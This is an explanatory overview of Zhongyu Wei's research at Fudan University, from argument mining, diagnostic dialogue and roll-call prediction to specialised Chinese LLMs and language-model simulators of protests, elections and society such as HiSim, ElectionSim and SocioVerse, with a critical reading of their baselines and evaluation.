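# Zhongyu Wei's research on social simulation with language models and on value alignment

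## From argument mining to specialised language models, 2014–2023

Zhongyu Wei (魏忠钰) is an associate professor at the School of Data Science of Fudan University in Shanghai, and directs its Data Intelligence and Social Computing Lab (Fudan DISC). Wei works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Since 2024, Wei and co-authors have built simulators of social movements (HiSim), elections (ElectionSim) and society in general (SocioVerse), using language models to play people. A language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or answers a prompt.

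This work bears on value alignment, which means making a model's behaviour reflect human values and norms. Values differ between groups, so anyone aligning a model has to decide whose values it should reflect and then check whether it does. Simulation is one way to check, because if a model cannot reproduce how a group thinks, the simulated group will vote or spend differently from the real one. CommunityBench (2026), a later test by Wei and a co-author, directly examines whether models can represent the preferences of particular communities.

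Wei received a doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2014 and was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, according to the Fudan University staff profile *Wei Zhongyu* (2021). By August 2016 Wei was publishing from Fudan. Wei also belongs to a larger language-processing group there under Xuanjing Huang, who co-authored most of the papers below. The profile lists Wei's special interests as processing images and text together and computational argumentation, the analysis of arguments by computer. Wei later sat on the editorial board of *Reclaiming the Value of Deep Thinking* (2026), a survey of AI in the social sciences and humanities by the MOE Lab for National Development and Intelligent Governance, with a chapter on social simulation.

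### Basic concepts

Social simulation means running many agents together to reproduce or predict how a real population behaves. An agent is a simulated person or organisation whose actions come from a language model, a fixed rule or a learned policy. In the older tradition of agent-based models, agents follow simple rules and the researcher observes the group outcome. To make agents resemble actual people, researchers can draw them from a user pool, a collection of real social media users and their posts.

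Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models.

"Alignment" has two meanings in this research. Value alignment concerns how a model ought to behave. For example, a medical assistant that answers a worried parent fully and kindly is better aligned than one that answers curtly. Community-level alignment is a form of value alignment that fits a model to the shared preferences of a social group, instead of to everyone at once or to each individual. Simulation alignment, the sense used in the SocioVerse papers, means accurately matching a simulated population, its surroundings and its behaviour to the real ones. If a third of a country's voters distrust newspapers, about a third of the simulated voters should too, whether or not the distrust is reasonable.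 The two aims can conflict, since a model trained to be polite and fair-minded may play a prejudiced voter badly.

### Persuasion, diagnosis and votes

Wei's early work at Fudan included argument mining, the automatic detection of claims and reasons in text. In *Is This Post Persuasive?*, Wei, Liu and Li (2016) tried to predict which comments in an online debate readers would find persuasive. Their data came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They kept 1,785 long discussions containing 374,472 comments.

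The forum offers two possible measures of persuasion. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind, but only 0.5% of comments had one. The researchers therefore used karma, the number of votes for a comment minus the votes against it. Early comments collect more votes than late ones regardless of quality, so to limit this effect they ranked only the first ten comments in each discussion.

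The ranking program learned from pairs of comments in which one had clearly more karma than the other. It used three groups of features:

- surface features of the text, such as length and punctuation;
- social features, such as how many replies a comment drew;
- argument features, such as the share of sentences that made an argument and how closely the comment matched the post it answered.

The researchers scored each ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain, which equals 1 for a perfect order and gives most weight to the top places. For the top place alone, a random order scored 0.258, surface features 0.372 and the order of posting 0.460. Argument features and social features each scored 0.475, and everything combined, including posting order and the author's reputation, scored 0.521. Argument quality helped, but on its own it was only slightly better than posting order. When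 more than about twenty comments were available, social features did better than argument features. Karma measures approval by onlookers, which is not quite the same as a change of mind.

Medical dialogue was a second line of research. In *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018) started from the observation that patients rarely mention every relevant symptom at first. They collected 710 records from the children's department of a Chinese medical website, on infant diarrhoea, indigestion, bronchitis and upper respiratory infection. In one record, a parent reports that a baby has phlegm and watery diarrhoea and asks what medicine to give. The parent says the baby has no cough when the doctor asks, but when asked whether the baby chokes on milk, says the baby sometimes vomits it.

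The team turned each record into a simulated patient, which opened with the symptoms from the parent's message and used the rest of the record to answer questions. It answered "true", "false" or, if the record did not mention the symptom, "not sure". At each turn, the diagnostic system either asked about another symptom or named a disease. It learned by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards. A correct diagnosis earned 44 points, a failed dialogue lost 22, and each turn carried a one-point penalty to discourage needless questions.

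A neural network estimated the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, where the state records the symptoms known so far and the recent turns of the dialogue. Training moved each estimate towards

r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′),

which is the immediate reward r plus the slightly discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. A question about coughing earns nothing in itself, but it gains value if the answer tends to lead to a correct diagnosis later.

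In tests the system diagnosed 65% of simulated patients correctly, in about five turns. A system with hand-written rules diagnosed 23% correctly, in seventeen turns. A classifier that asked no questions and saw only the symptoms in the opening message was right 59% of the time, while one given every symptom in the record was right 71% of the time. The dialogue system thus achieved about half of the gain possible from good questioning. The test was easy, though, because there were only four possible diseases and the simulated patient never misunderstood a question or contradicted the record.

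The third line of research concerned politicians. Political scientists commonly estimate a legislator's views with an ideal point model, which uses past votes to place legislators and bills on a scale. In *Joint Representation Learning of Legislator and Legislation for Roll Call Prediction* (2020), Yang, Lin, Wei and colleagues objected that this method largely ignores the context of the legislation. The method also fails for newly elected members, who have no past votes. In *Align Voting Behavior with Public Statements for Legislator Representation Learning* (2021), Mou, Wei and colleagues tried to fill this gap with what members of the United States Congress wrote on Twitter.

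They combined about 1.2 million individual votes, cast by 906 legislators since 2009, with tweets from the 735 legislators whose accounts they could find. Hashtags were informative. In a dispute over an abortion ban, for example, supporters used #life and #TheyFeelPain, while opponents used #Choice and #WhatWomenWant.

The researchers arranged legislators, bills and hashtags in one network. Its links recorded, for example, who had sponsored a bill together, who had used which hashtag, and which bills and hashtags shared vocabulary. Each item in the network had a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the model updated the vector from those of its neighbours:

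hᵢ′ = σ(W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ Wᵣhⱼ / cᵢᵣ)

Here hᵢ is the item's current vector and hⱼ is a neighbour's. Each type of link r has its own learned weight matrix Wᵣ, cᵢᵣ adjusts for the strength of the links, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. A newcomer to Congress with no voting record therefore gets a useful vector through co-sponsors and hashtags. The model learned to predict votes and legislators' hashtags at the same time. A further training term pulled together the vectors of legislators who followed each other on Twitter.

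In the hardest test, the model trained on one two-year Congress and predicted votes in the next, including those of new members. Always guessing "yes" was right 77.4% of the time, and the 2020 model was right 85.8%. A version of the new network trained on votes alone reached 89.8%, so about four points of the improvement over the 2020 model did not depend on the hashtag task. Mou and colleagues report that their full model improved vote prediction significantly.

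This study is the closest of the early ones to the later election simulations, which also use social media posts to predict how people will vote. Congress publishes how each member voted, so the researchers could check every prediction against that member's actual vote. Predictions in the election simulations can be checked only against official totals, because ordinary voters cast secret ballots.

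### Three specialised models

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the lab fine-tuned Chinese language models for medicine, law and finance. The scores below come from experiments that year, and general-purpose models several generations newer have since replaced all the models compared. The group has also moved on to systems such as FinTeam (2025) and SpeechMedAssist (2026), which are listed on the *Zhongyu Wei* page of dblp, a computer-science bibliography.

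All three models build on Baichuan-13B, an open Chinese model with about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT wrote or rewrote much of their training material.

In *DISC-MedLLM*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that would question a patient over several turns, as the 2018 system did, but in free conversation and about any illness. Most of their data was 420,000 real online consultations, rewritten by GPT-3.5. They instructed it to keep the key information in the doctor's reply, remove slang, add explanation, and drop anything an AI doctor could not do, such as looking at a scan. Another 50,000 examples came from a medical knowledge graph, a database of diseases, drugs, symptoms and their relations, which they sampled to match the mix of hospital departments in real consultations. They then fine-tuned the model a second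 time on about 2,000 dialogues, prepared under human supervision, that showed the style they preferred.

This design involves both meanings of alignment. The researchers wanted the training data to match real consultations, but they did not want the model to copy doctors in every respect. They observed that doctors tend to be brief and often show too little empathy, so they took the medical content from doctors and much of the bedside manner from ChatGPT.

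To test how well DISC-MedLLM handled conversation, the team had GPT-3.5 play the patient for three rounds and GPT-4 grade the doctor from 1 to 5. The simulated patient in 2018 had followed fixed rules, whereas this one was a language model, as the simulated voters and protesters in later work would be. On 73 detailed clinical cases, DISC-MedLLM had the highest average, 4.69, against 4.68 for HuatuoGPT, a rival Chinese medical model, and 4.64 for GPT-4. It led because it readily asked questions, but its accuracy score of 4.47 ranked fifth of the six models. On two further sets of 120 questions each, where patients mostly stated clearly what they wanted, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored higher.

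In law, the main difficulty was reasoning. For *DISC-LawLLM*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite legal answers as syllogisms, with the law as the major premise, the facts as the minor premise and the judgment as the conclusion. In one example, a Ms Wang tells her employer that she is five months pregnant, and two weeks later the company moves to dismiss her, saying she is not up to the job. Chinese regulations forbid dismissing a woman because she is pregnant. Since Ms Wang is pregnant and has met the company's standards, the model's answer is that the company may not dismiss her and that she should go to labour arbitration.

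The regulation in this answer came from a search. The system stores the text of Chinese laws from more than fifty categories as vectors, finds the passages most similar to the user's question, and gives them to the model with the question. The team can update this library when the law changes without retraining the model. To teach the model to use such passages, the researchers included 39,000 training examples, each with a legal reference. Their published scores are for the model without the search step, so they do not show how much the search helped.

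DISC-LawLLM compared best with its competitors on exam questions with more than one correct answer. It answered 19.9% of those from China's national judicial examination correctly, against 10.6% for GPT-3.5. The researchers took these questions from 2018 to 2022 because many legal models had trained on earlier papers. In a separate test with 300 written answers, GPT-3.5 graded the answers using a reference answer to reduce bias. DISC-LawLLM had the highest average score, 3.39 out of 5. But GPT-3.5 had also shaped the model's training data, and it may favour answers that resemble its own.

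In *DISC-FinLLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the work among four "experts", which handle conversation, tasks such as extracting facts from news, calculation, and answers based on retrieved documents. Each expert is a small add-on to the same base model, trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to W, giving W + BA. A and B contain far fewer numbers than W, so training takes fewer computing resources. A user can switch experts by loading a different add-on.

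The calculation expert can call four tools: a calculator, an equation solver, a counter and a table of the normal distribution. When it writes a command for one of them, text generation pauses, the tool computes the result, and generation continues with the result inserted. On just over 100 hand-made financial problems, the untuned Baichuan model found the right formula 20% of the time, but both the right formula and the right result only 12% of the time. The calculation expert scored 35% on both measures. The tools had eliminated the arithmetic errors, and all the remaining failures were in setting up the problem.

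The researchers also argued that separate experts work better than a single model trained on all the data. The four experts scored 50.6% to 51.6% on finance exams, compared with 48.7% for the single model. However, the researchers trained the experts with LoRA and the single model by changing all its weights, so either the training method or the use of separate experts could explain the gap.

Multiple-choice exams come closest to a common measure for the three models. The table gives average percentages of correct answers when each prompt included a few solved examples. Baichuan-13B-Chat is the general-purpose chat version of the base model.

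| Model and exams | Specialised model | Baichuan-13B-Chat | GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISC-MedLLM, medicine | 39.8 | 29.9 | 49.6 |
| DISC-LawLLM, law | 37.1 | 30.8 | 34.1 |
| DISC-FinLLM (best expert), finance | 51.6 | 49.4 | 55.0 |

Fine-tuning helped in every case, though by very different amounts, and only the legal model overtook OpenAI's. The medical gain depended on having solved examples in the prompt. Without them, DISC-MedLLM scored 37.6%, slightly below Baichuan-13B-Chat's 38.7%. These results suggest that specialised training in 2023 changed how a model conducted a consultation or laid out an argument more reliably than it added knowledge.

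### Comparing models that read images

The same group worked on large vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. Many older datasets tested such abilities, but they required rigid outputs, such as a single word or the coordinates of a box. The new models tended to answer in whole sentences, which a scoring program could easily mark wrong. *ReForm-Eval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rewrote 61 existing datasets so that one procedure could score every model. Tasks such as reading signs or describing a picture stayed open-ended, and nearly everything else became multiple choice.

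One item began as a photograph in which a human annotator had drawn a box around an object and labelled it "mouse". In the rewritten version, the photograph has a red box, and the question is which object the box contains: (A) person, (B) potted plant, (C) mouse or (D) tv. The original label supplies the correct answer. The program draws wrong answers first from other objects in the same picture, so that a model cannot succeed merely by listing the picture's contents. The method needs little new human labelling. It produced more than 500,000 test items, and the published experiments used a tenth of them.

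The researchers compared 16 open models and scored the multiple-choice questions in two ways. In the first, the model wrote an answer and the program searched it for the letter of an option. In the second, the program chose the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The choice of method changed the ranking. On recognising details, BLIVA scored 43.4% with written answers and 78.2% with probabilities, so much of its apparent weakness in vision was difficulty following instructions.

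*ReForm-Eval* also measured how consistent the models' answers were. The researchers asked each model the same question several times with small changes and computed the entropy of its answers, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of trials in which it chose option i. Entropy is zero if the model always makes the same choice, and it rises as the choices vary more. When the models wrote their answers, rewording the instruction produced an average entropy of 0.16, changing the option labels produced 0.33, and shuffling the options produced 0.55. Surveys of simulated people run the same risk, because an answer that depends on the order of the options reveals little about the person the model is playing.

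## Simulating social movements and elections, 2024–2025

HiSim, the group's first large simulator, simulates how Twitter users reacted to a protest movement and how their opinions shifted. Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) considered it impractical to run a language model for each of thousands of participants. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, they therefore used language models only for the small minority of users who write most of the posts, and simple mathematical rules for everyone else.

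### Replaying protests on Twitter

Each simulation had 1,000 users. GPT-3.5 played 300 "core users", who were the 100 most retweeted people and 200 active users from their networks. The researchers picked the other 700, called "ordinary users", at random from people who tweeted during the event. A full run cost 20 to 30 dollars, and adding more ordinary users hardly affected the running time.

A core user's profile came from a real person's biography and tweets. It included the person's political leaning, influence and typical role in conversation, such as starting ideas or passing them on. At each step, the program gave GPT-3.5 this profile, some relevant memories, the latest news and recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The model then chose to post, retweet, reply, like or do nothing. In one example, an activist account received the news that guests at the Golden Globe Awards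 wore black in solidarity with victims of sexual violence, and the model retweeted a supportive comment.

Ordinary users don't write posts. Each has only an attitude score between −1 (strongly against the movement) and +1 (strongly for it), initially estimated from the real person's tweets. When a core user posts, a language model labels the post's stance and a sentiment program measures its strength. Together these give a score that ordinary users can respond to. Ordinary users don't influence core users, because the researchers judged that effect to be slight. HiSim therefore cannot reproduce a movement in which the quieter majority changes its leaders' minds.

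The researchers tried five rules from earlier research for updating the scores. In the simplest, the bounded confidence model, people respond only to views fairly close to their own. When user i meets user j,

aᵢ′ = aᵢ + α(aⱼ − aᵢ) if |aⱼ − aᵢ| < ε,

and otherwise aᵢ stays the same. Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two attitudes, ε is the largest difference that user i will tolerate, and α sets how far user i moves. For #MeToo, the movement against sexual abuse, the best-fitting values were α = 0.10 and ε = 0.30. A user at 0.20 who meets someone at 0.40 moves a tenth of the way, to 0.22. Someone at 0.60 is too far away to have any effect. Another rule, the social judgement model, adds repulsion. With its #MeToo settings, a user at 0.20 who meets an opponent at −0.80 moves away from the opponent, to 0.35.

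Mou and colleagues replayed three movements, fitting the rules on one period and testing them on a later one:

- #MeToo, from its start in October 2017 to the Golden Globes in January 2018;
- the abortion dispute, from the leak of the Supreme Court's draft opinion in May 2022 to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in June;
- Black Lives Matter, in the first and second weeks after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

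For individual posts, GPT-3.5 matched the real user's stance 96.8% of the time for #MeToo, 94.3% for the abortion dispute and 89.9% for Black Lives Matter. But nearly all the real posts in the test were supportive, and by the paper's counts, always guessing "support" would have been right more often, at 97.8%, 98.1% and 96.2%. Similarly, the model correctly predicted whether a user would write a post or retweet one in 67% to 78% of cases, whereas always guessing "retweet" would have been right in 81% to 94%. The researchers acknowledge that the model struggled to produce content that was not supportive.

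The results for overall opinion are stronger. The researchers compared HiSim with simulations in which all 1,000 users followed the rules. Adding language models improved the correlation between simulated and real average opinion in all fifteen combinations of five rules and three movements. With the bounded confidence rule in the abortion dispute, the correlation rose from −0.78 to 0.36. The best correlation for each movement was between 0.61 and 0.76, but no single rule was best for all three, and each run had only 14 steps. In eight of the fifteen comparisons, adding language models moved the simulated level of support further from the real average, which the researchers attribute to GPT-3.5's tendency to take clear positions.

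They also used HiSim to test ways of breaking up echo chambers, in which people mostly read views like their own. Showing simulated #MeToo users opposing opinions made what they read and wrote least alike, but it also produced the most toxic conversation. Encouraging debate under public hashtags produced the least toxic conversation. Such trials would probably cost a platform more to run on real users. However, the researchers note that language models tend to be more polite than real people on social media.

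### Building an electorate

For *ElectionSim*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) started with 171 million tweets that 9.6 million users had posted in 2020. They removed non-English posts, repetitive accounts, and users with too few posts. This left 1,006,517 users with 30 posts each. Some of these users may live outside the United States.

Because tweets don't include the user's age or party, the researchers had three commercial language models label 10,000 users, took the majority answer, and trained smaller classifiers on the results to label the rest. *SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that draws on the same pool, reports accuracies from 78% for race to 90% for age, with 85% for party.

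Twitter users are not a fair sample of voters, so the team had to choose the right mix for each state. The Census Bureau's 2022 figures gave gender, age and race. The 2020 survey by the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic project, gave ideology and party. These sources supplied a total for each attribute, but the researchers also needed the combinations, such as the number of young conservative women. They estimated these with iterative proportional fitting, which scales the rows of a table to their correct totals, then the columns, and repeats:

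x ← x × (row target / row total), then x ← x × (column target / column total).

Suppose a starting sample of 100 people has 50 people under 45 and 60 Democrats, while the real electorate has 30 people under 45 and 50 Democrats per 100. The table shows each cell before and after fitting.

| | Democrat | Republican | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 40 → 23.5 | 10 → 6.5 | 30 |
| 45 and over | 20 → 26.5 | 30 → 43.5 | 70 |
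| Target | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The top row adds up to 50 and should be 30, so the first step multiplies it by 0.6, giving 24 and 6. The bottom row is multiplied by 1.4, giving 28 and 42. The row totals are now correct, but there are 52 Democrats and 48 Republicans. Scaling the columns to 50 each gives 23.1 and 6.3 in the top row and 26.9 and 43.8 in the bottom row. The row totals are now slightly off again, and further rounds bring the table to the values shown.

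Fitting does not change the link between age and party. The ratio (40 × 30) / (10 × 20) equals 6 in the starting table, and the corresponding ratio in the final table is also 6. Fitting therefore corrects the number of voters of each kind, but not any difference in views between Republicans who tweet and Republicans who do not.

ElectionSim and SocioVerse both apply the method to gender, race, age, ideology and party in each state. Of the 918 totals, 888 came within 5% of their targets, though the numbers usually did not fully converge.

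The simulated voters then answered 49 questions on 24 topics, adapted from the ANES survey. They included which party would handle the economy better and whether federal spending on public schools should rise. The researchers first checked the method on 1,000 real ANES respondents, giving each model a person's characteristics and comparing its answers with the person's own. GPT-4o matched 76.2% of all answers and 81.2% on six questions closely related to voting. On a score that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, it reached only 56.0 out of 100 across all questions. Simulated answers were also more concentrated on the popular options than real ones. A simulation can therefore predict the majority well while misrepresenting smaller groups, a serious weakness if it is meant to represent a particular community's values.

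It is unclear how SocioVerse converted questionnaire answers into votes, because the questionnaire has no question about which candidate the person supports. Its only item under "Voting Behavior" is "order of major party candidate names", with the options "Democrat first" and "Republican first". ANES (2021) lists this as a separate variable from voting intention. The item may be a mislabelled vote question, or the models may have treated it as a request to rank the candidates.

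### Results for the states

The papers measure accuracy by the share of states called correctly, counting Washington, D.C., as a state. They also measure how far the vote shares were off, using root mean square error:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (p̂ₛ − pₛ)²]

Here p̂ₛ is a candidate's simulated share of the two-party vote in state s, pₛ is the real share, and n is the number of states. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. In Michigan, for example, ElectionSim gave Joe Biden 54.1% against a real 51.4%, an error of 0.027. Over Michigan and five other states, the RMSE was 0.044. An older rule-based model, developed by Gao, Wang and colleagues at Fudan, scored 0.048 on the same states. *General Decision Models* (2026) explains that, for whole maps, ElectionSim averages the absolute errors of the individual states.

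Zhang and colleagues ran the larger test with 331,836 agents, about one for every thousand Americans. Each agent had 12 attributes, but the researchers matched only five of them to the population. Qwen2.5-72b, an open Chinese model, predicted 47 of 51 states correctly, with an error of 0.037, and 12 of 15 battleground states. DeepSeek-V3 also predicted 47 states correctly, including 13 battlegrounds, while Llama3-70b predicted 43 states correctly, including 11 battlegrounds.

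The researchers ran an ablation, removing one component of the method at a time to see which ones mattered. The table shows how many of the 15 battlegrounds each version predicted correctly, with the vote-share error in brackets.

| Simulated voters | Qwen2.5-72b | Llama3-70b | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12 (0.031) | 11 (0.045) | 12 (0.039) |
| Without past posts | 12 (0.033) | 8 (0.051) | 12 (0.052) |
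| Without past posts or the real demographic mix | 9 (0.370) | 9 (0.386) | 10 (0.323) |

Past posts considerably improved Llama's calls but didn't change how many Qwen got right. The demographic mix affected the vote shares far more than past posts did. In a state where the parties are nearly level, an error of 0.370 means one candidate gets roughly 87% of the simulated vote. In ElectionSim's national version of this test, Qwen with randomly chosen Twitter users called 26 of 51 states correctly. Biden won 26 in 2020, so predicting a Biden win in every state would have scored the same.

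SocioVerse does not name the election year, but it was almost certainly 2020. The bottom row of the table matches Zhang and colleagues' earlier ElectionSim results for 2020 to three decimal places, as do several of the state counts. The row probably came from that earlier experiment, which used a tenth as many agents, so the comparison with the full method may not be exact.

### Simple baselines and known outcomes

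Most American states vote for the same party from one presidential election to the next. Only Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin changed sides between 2016 and 2020, so copying the 2016 winners would have called 46 states correctly, one fewer than Qwen. All five are among the fifteen battlegrounds ElectionSim lists for 2024. If its 2020 list was the same, copying would have called 10 battlegrounds correctly, against Qwen's 12. Neither paper makes this comparison. In the six states where ElectionSim's vote shares had an error of 0.044, repeating the official 2016 shares gives an error below 0.02.

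The models could also have learned the result in training, since Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini all came out in 2024, after Biden's victory had been widely covered online. The ElectionSim team told each model that the year was 2020 and withheld posts from November 2020 onwards. This kept the result out of the prompt but could not remove it from what the model had already learned. The researchers suggest "some degree of knowledge leakage" to explain why GPT-4o-mini's vote shares were slightly better without the posts and their cut-off date. The voter pool also included tweets up to 29 December, and the researchers do not mention a cut-off for the tweets they used to infer party labels.

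HiSim has a similar weakness, because its GPT-3.5 model dates from 2023, after the movements it simulates, which took place from 2017 to 2022. One profile for January 2018 mentions support for Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, who became running mates only in 2020, so the profile was probably based on later posts.

However, language models can simulate an election incorrectly even when its result was presumably in their training data. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) had language models invent voters' profiles and then vote as those people. The simulated results of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted to the left as the models added more detail to the profiles.

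Party labels may explain more of the 2020 score than memory does. The researchers gave the simulation each state's mix of Democrats and Republicans, estimated from a survey taken in the election year. When they removed party from the individual profiles, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the vote-related questions fell from 80.3% to 74.7%. Removing ideology lowered it only to 79.7%. They conclude that party affiliation is pivotal in predicting votes. But they did not repeat the state test without party labels, or compare it with a program that gives every Democrat's vote to Biden and every Republican's to Donald Trump, so it is unclear how much the language model added. In one published interview, an agent described as a conservative Democrat gives Harris's "progressive policies" as a reason to vote for her, which suggests that the model followed the party label over the ideology.

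### The 2024 forecast

ElectionSim also contains a forecast for 2024. According to *GA-S³* (2025), a paper on another simulator, it was made before the result was announced. This makes it a cleaner test, since no model could have learned the outcome. The forecast still used demographic data from 2020 and 2022. ElectionSim's text has Harris winning 8 of the 15 battleground states and holding "a certain advantage" overall, but its table gives her only 7.

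According to the table, the forecast was right in 12 of the 15 battlegrounds and wrong in Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania, all of which Trump won. Six states had changed sides since 2020, all of them battlegrounds, so predicting the same winners as in 2020 would have been right in only 9. The forecast beat this baseline by three states, a wider margin than in 2020. Combined with the actual results in the other states, its predictions would have given Trump the presidency by 272 electoral votes to 266. The predicted vote shares were much less accurate. The simulation gave Harris 66% in New Hampshire, which she won by about three points.

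Shiping Tang, a co-author of ElectionSim, led a separate forecast that used rules instead of language models. Pekingnology's *Tang Shiping predicts Trump "highly likely" to win* (2024) reproduces the team's announcement of 3 November, which put Trump's chance of victory above 60%. The forecast had Trump winning five of eight close states and Harris three. Trump won all eight, so the forecast was right in five, while ElectionSim's table was right in six.

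*General Decision Models* reports a full ElectionSim run of the 2024 US presidential election, with one agent per thousand people. GPT-4o-mini predicted the winner in 46 of 51 states (counting D.C.) and 11 of 15 battlegrounds. Its average error was 3.1 percentage points, and its results leaned 2.3 points towards Harris. Repeating the 2020 results would have given the correct winner in 45 states. A newer model designed to predict decisions got 47 states and 12 battlegrounds right, but its average error was 6.5 points.

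## Building general simulators of society, 2025–2026

The group designed HiSim for protests and ElectionSim for elections. Zhang and colleagues intended SocioVerse, released in April 2025, as a single framework for many kinds of study. Its four parts are meant to match a simulation's surroundings, people, interactions and behaviour to the real ones.

### One person's path through SocioVerse

A graduate student might post about laptops and exams on Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social media platform. Researchers want to predict how people like her will react to the release of ChatGPT.

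The social environment supplies the background, such as dated news, social statistics and posts she might see in her feed. The user engine holds her own posts and labels such as her age and education. It also selects other users so the simulated group has the same mix of people as the target audience. The scenario engine sets the format, which can be a questionnaire, an interview, an experiment or an exchange on social media. Here it is a questionnaire with 18 statements.

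The behaviour engine then passes all this to a language model, which answers as the student. For example, the model rates the statement that ChatGPT will definitely improve her work and study efficiency from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). For less influential users, the engine can use mathematical rules instead, as HiSim does.

The 2025 version implemented only part of this design. All three published tests, including the election test, used questionnaires, so the simulated people never influenced one another.

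The user pool adds 9.2 million Rednote users to ElectionSim's 1.0 million users of X (formerly Twitter). The Rednote users average only 4.5 posts each, which is little evidence about a person. Zhang and colleagues list 15 attributes, including income, religion, party, personality and hobbies, and state that a separate classifier infers each one, but they report results for only five classifiers on X and four on Rednote. For other attributes, language models labelled only the users chosen for a study. The Rednote classifiers' accuracy ranged from 75% for consumption level to 95% for education. They were trained on language-model labels that matched human annotators' labels 85% of the time.

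### Reactions to ChatGPT and household spending

The news test used 20,000 agents based on Rednote users interested in technology. Their answers covered six topics, including the risks and benefits of ChatGPT and whether people trusted it. The researchers compared these answers with the attitudes of real users who had discussed ChatGPT.

One of their measures was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one distribution is from another:

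D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the real share of answer i and qᵢ is the simulated share. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose real users split 50–50 on a question. A simulation that splits 60–40 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that splits 80–20 has a divergence of 0.22.

The spending test used 16,000 agents, distributed across 31 Chinese regions in proportion to population. The researchers generated the agents' incomes from regional averages and asked them what they spent each month on food, housing and six other categories. They compared the answers with official statistics from a survey of 160,000 families. The table gives the results of both tests. "Error" is a normalised root mean square error, and lower numbers are better throughout.

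| Model | News: KL | News: error | Spending: KL | Spending: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b | 0.668 | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.263 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.383 | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.196 | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.195 | 0.114 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

Llama was the worst model on news and the best on spending, so success in one test was no guide to the other.

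The news results are weak evidence because both sides of the comparison came from the same model. The researchers prompted each language model to play the users who had discussed ChatGPT, and treated its questionnaire answers as those users' real attitudes. A model that gave every person the same answers would have scored perfectly.

The spending test is better because it used official figures, but choosing from five spending brackets made the agents' task easier. China's official averages for 2023 were about 665 yuan a month for food and 508 yuan for housing. Both amounts fall in the middle bracket, as do the averages for five of the other six categories. An agent that always chose the middle bracket would have come fairly close to the national average, and the researchers do not report how such an agent would score. Every model for which they report results by category did worst on housing.

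### SocioVerse2

SocioVerse2 followed in September 2026. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe any simulation with one equation:

B = f(P, E)

P is the population, E is its environment and B is the resulting behaviour. The function f is the method for working out how those people act in that environment, and it can be a fixed rule, a language model, a learned policy or a mixture. Behaviour then changes the environment for the next step:

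Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, Bₜ)

For example, if several families leave a neighbourhood, the remaining families see the new mix of residents when they next decide whether to move.

Researchers can ask "what if" questions by splitting a simulation run into branches. In one example about how opinions spread, they split an eight-step run after step 4 and added a media campaign to one branch at step 5. Both branches had the same people, history and random seed, so the researchers attribute any later difference to the campaign.

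Between runs, a researcher can edit any part of the study, including the population, the data and the model. The system saves each version so the researcher can return to it. AI agents do much of the work of building a study, but they must ask before certain steps, such as starting a run that costs money.

In most of the published tests, the correct result was already known and the researchers decided which version to report. Choosing the version that best matches the known result can make a method look more accurate than it would be on new data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they report only the accepted versions and did not measure how much human editing improved the results.

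### Segregation in Chicago

One test extended Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which mild preferences for similar neighbours produce strong segregation. The researchers represented Chicago's 2.65 million residents with 19,235 weighted agents in 781 census tracts. The agents belonged to 241 household types, which differed in race, income, family and neighbourhood type. They decided where to live based on safety, schools, transport, housing costs, jobs, social ties and racial mix.

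The main measure was the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |xᵢ/X − yᵢ/Y|

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers of people from two groups in tract i, and X and Y are the citywide totals. The index is 0 if both groups are spread across tracts in the same way and 1 if they never share a tract. For Black and White residents of Chicago, the index was 0.835 in the 2010 census.

The researchers started from the 2010 map and moved 15% of households at random, which lowered the index to 0.716. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then decided over 15 steps which households were dissatisfied and where they should go. If the model represented households' choices well, the city should return to its original pattern. The table compares the result with those of five rule-based simulations.

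| Method | Black–White index after 15 steps |
|---|---|
| Random moves | about 0.05 |
| Schelling's rule, random destination | 0.743 |
| Language model | 0.782 |
| Schelling's rule, best destination | 0.788 |
| Weighted score for each tract | 0.839 |
| Separate threshold for each household type | 0.875 |
| 2010 census | 0.835 |

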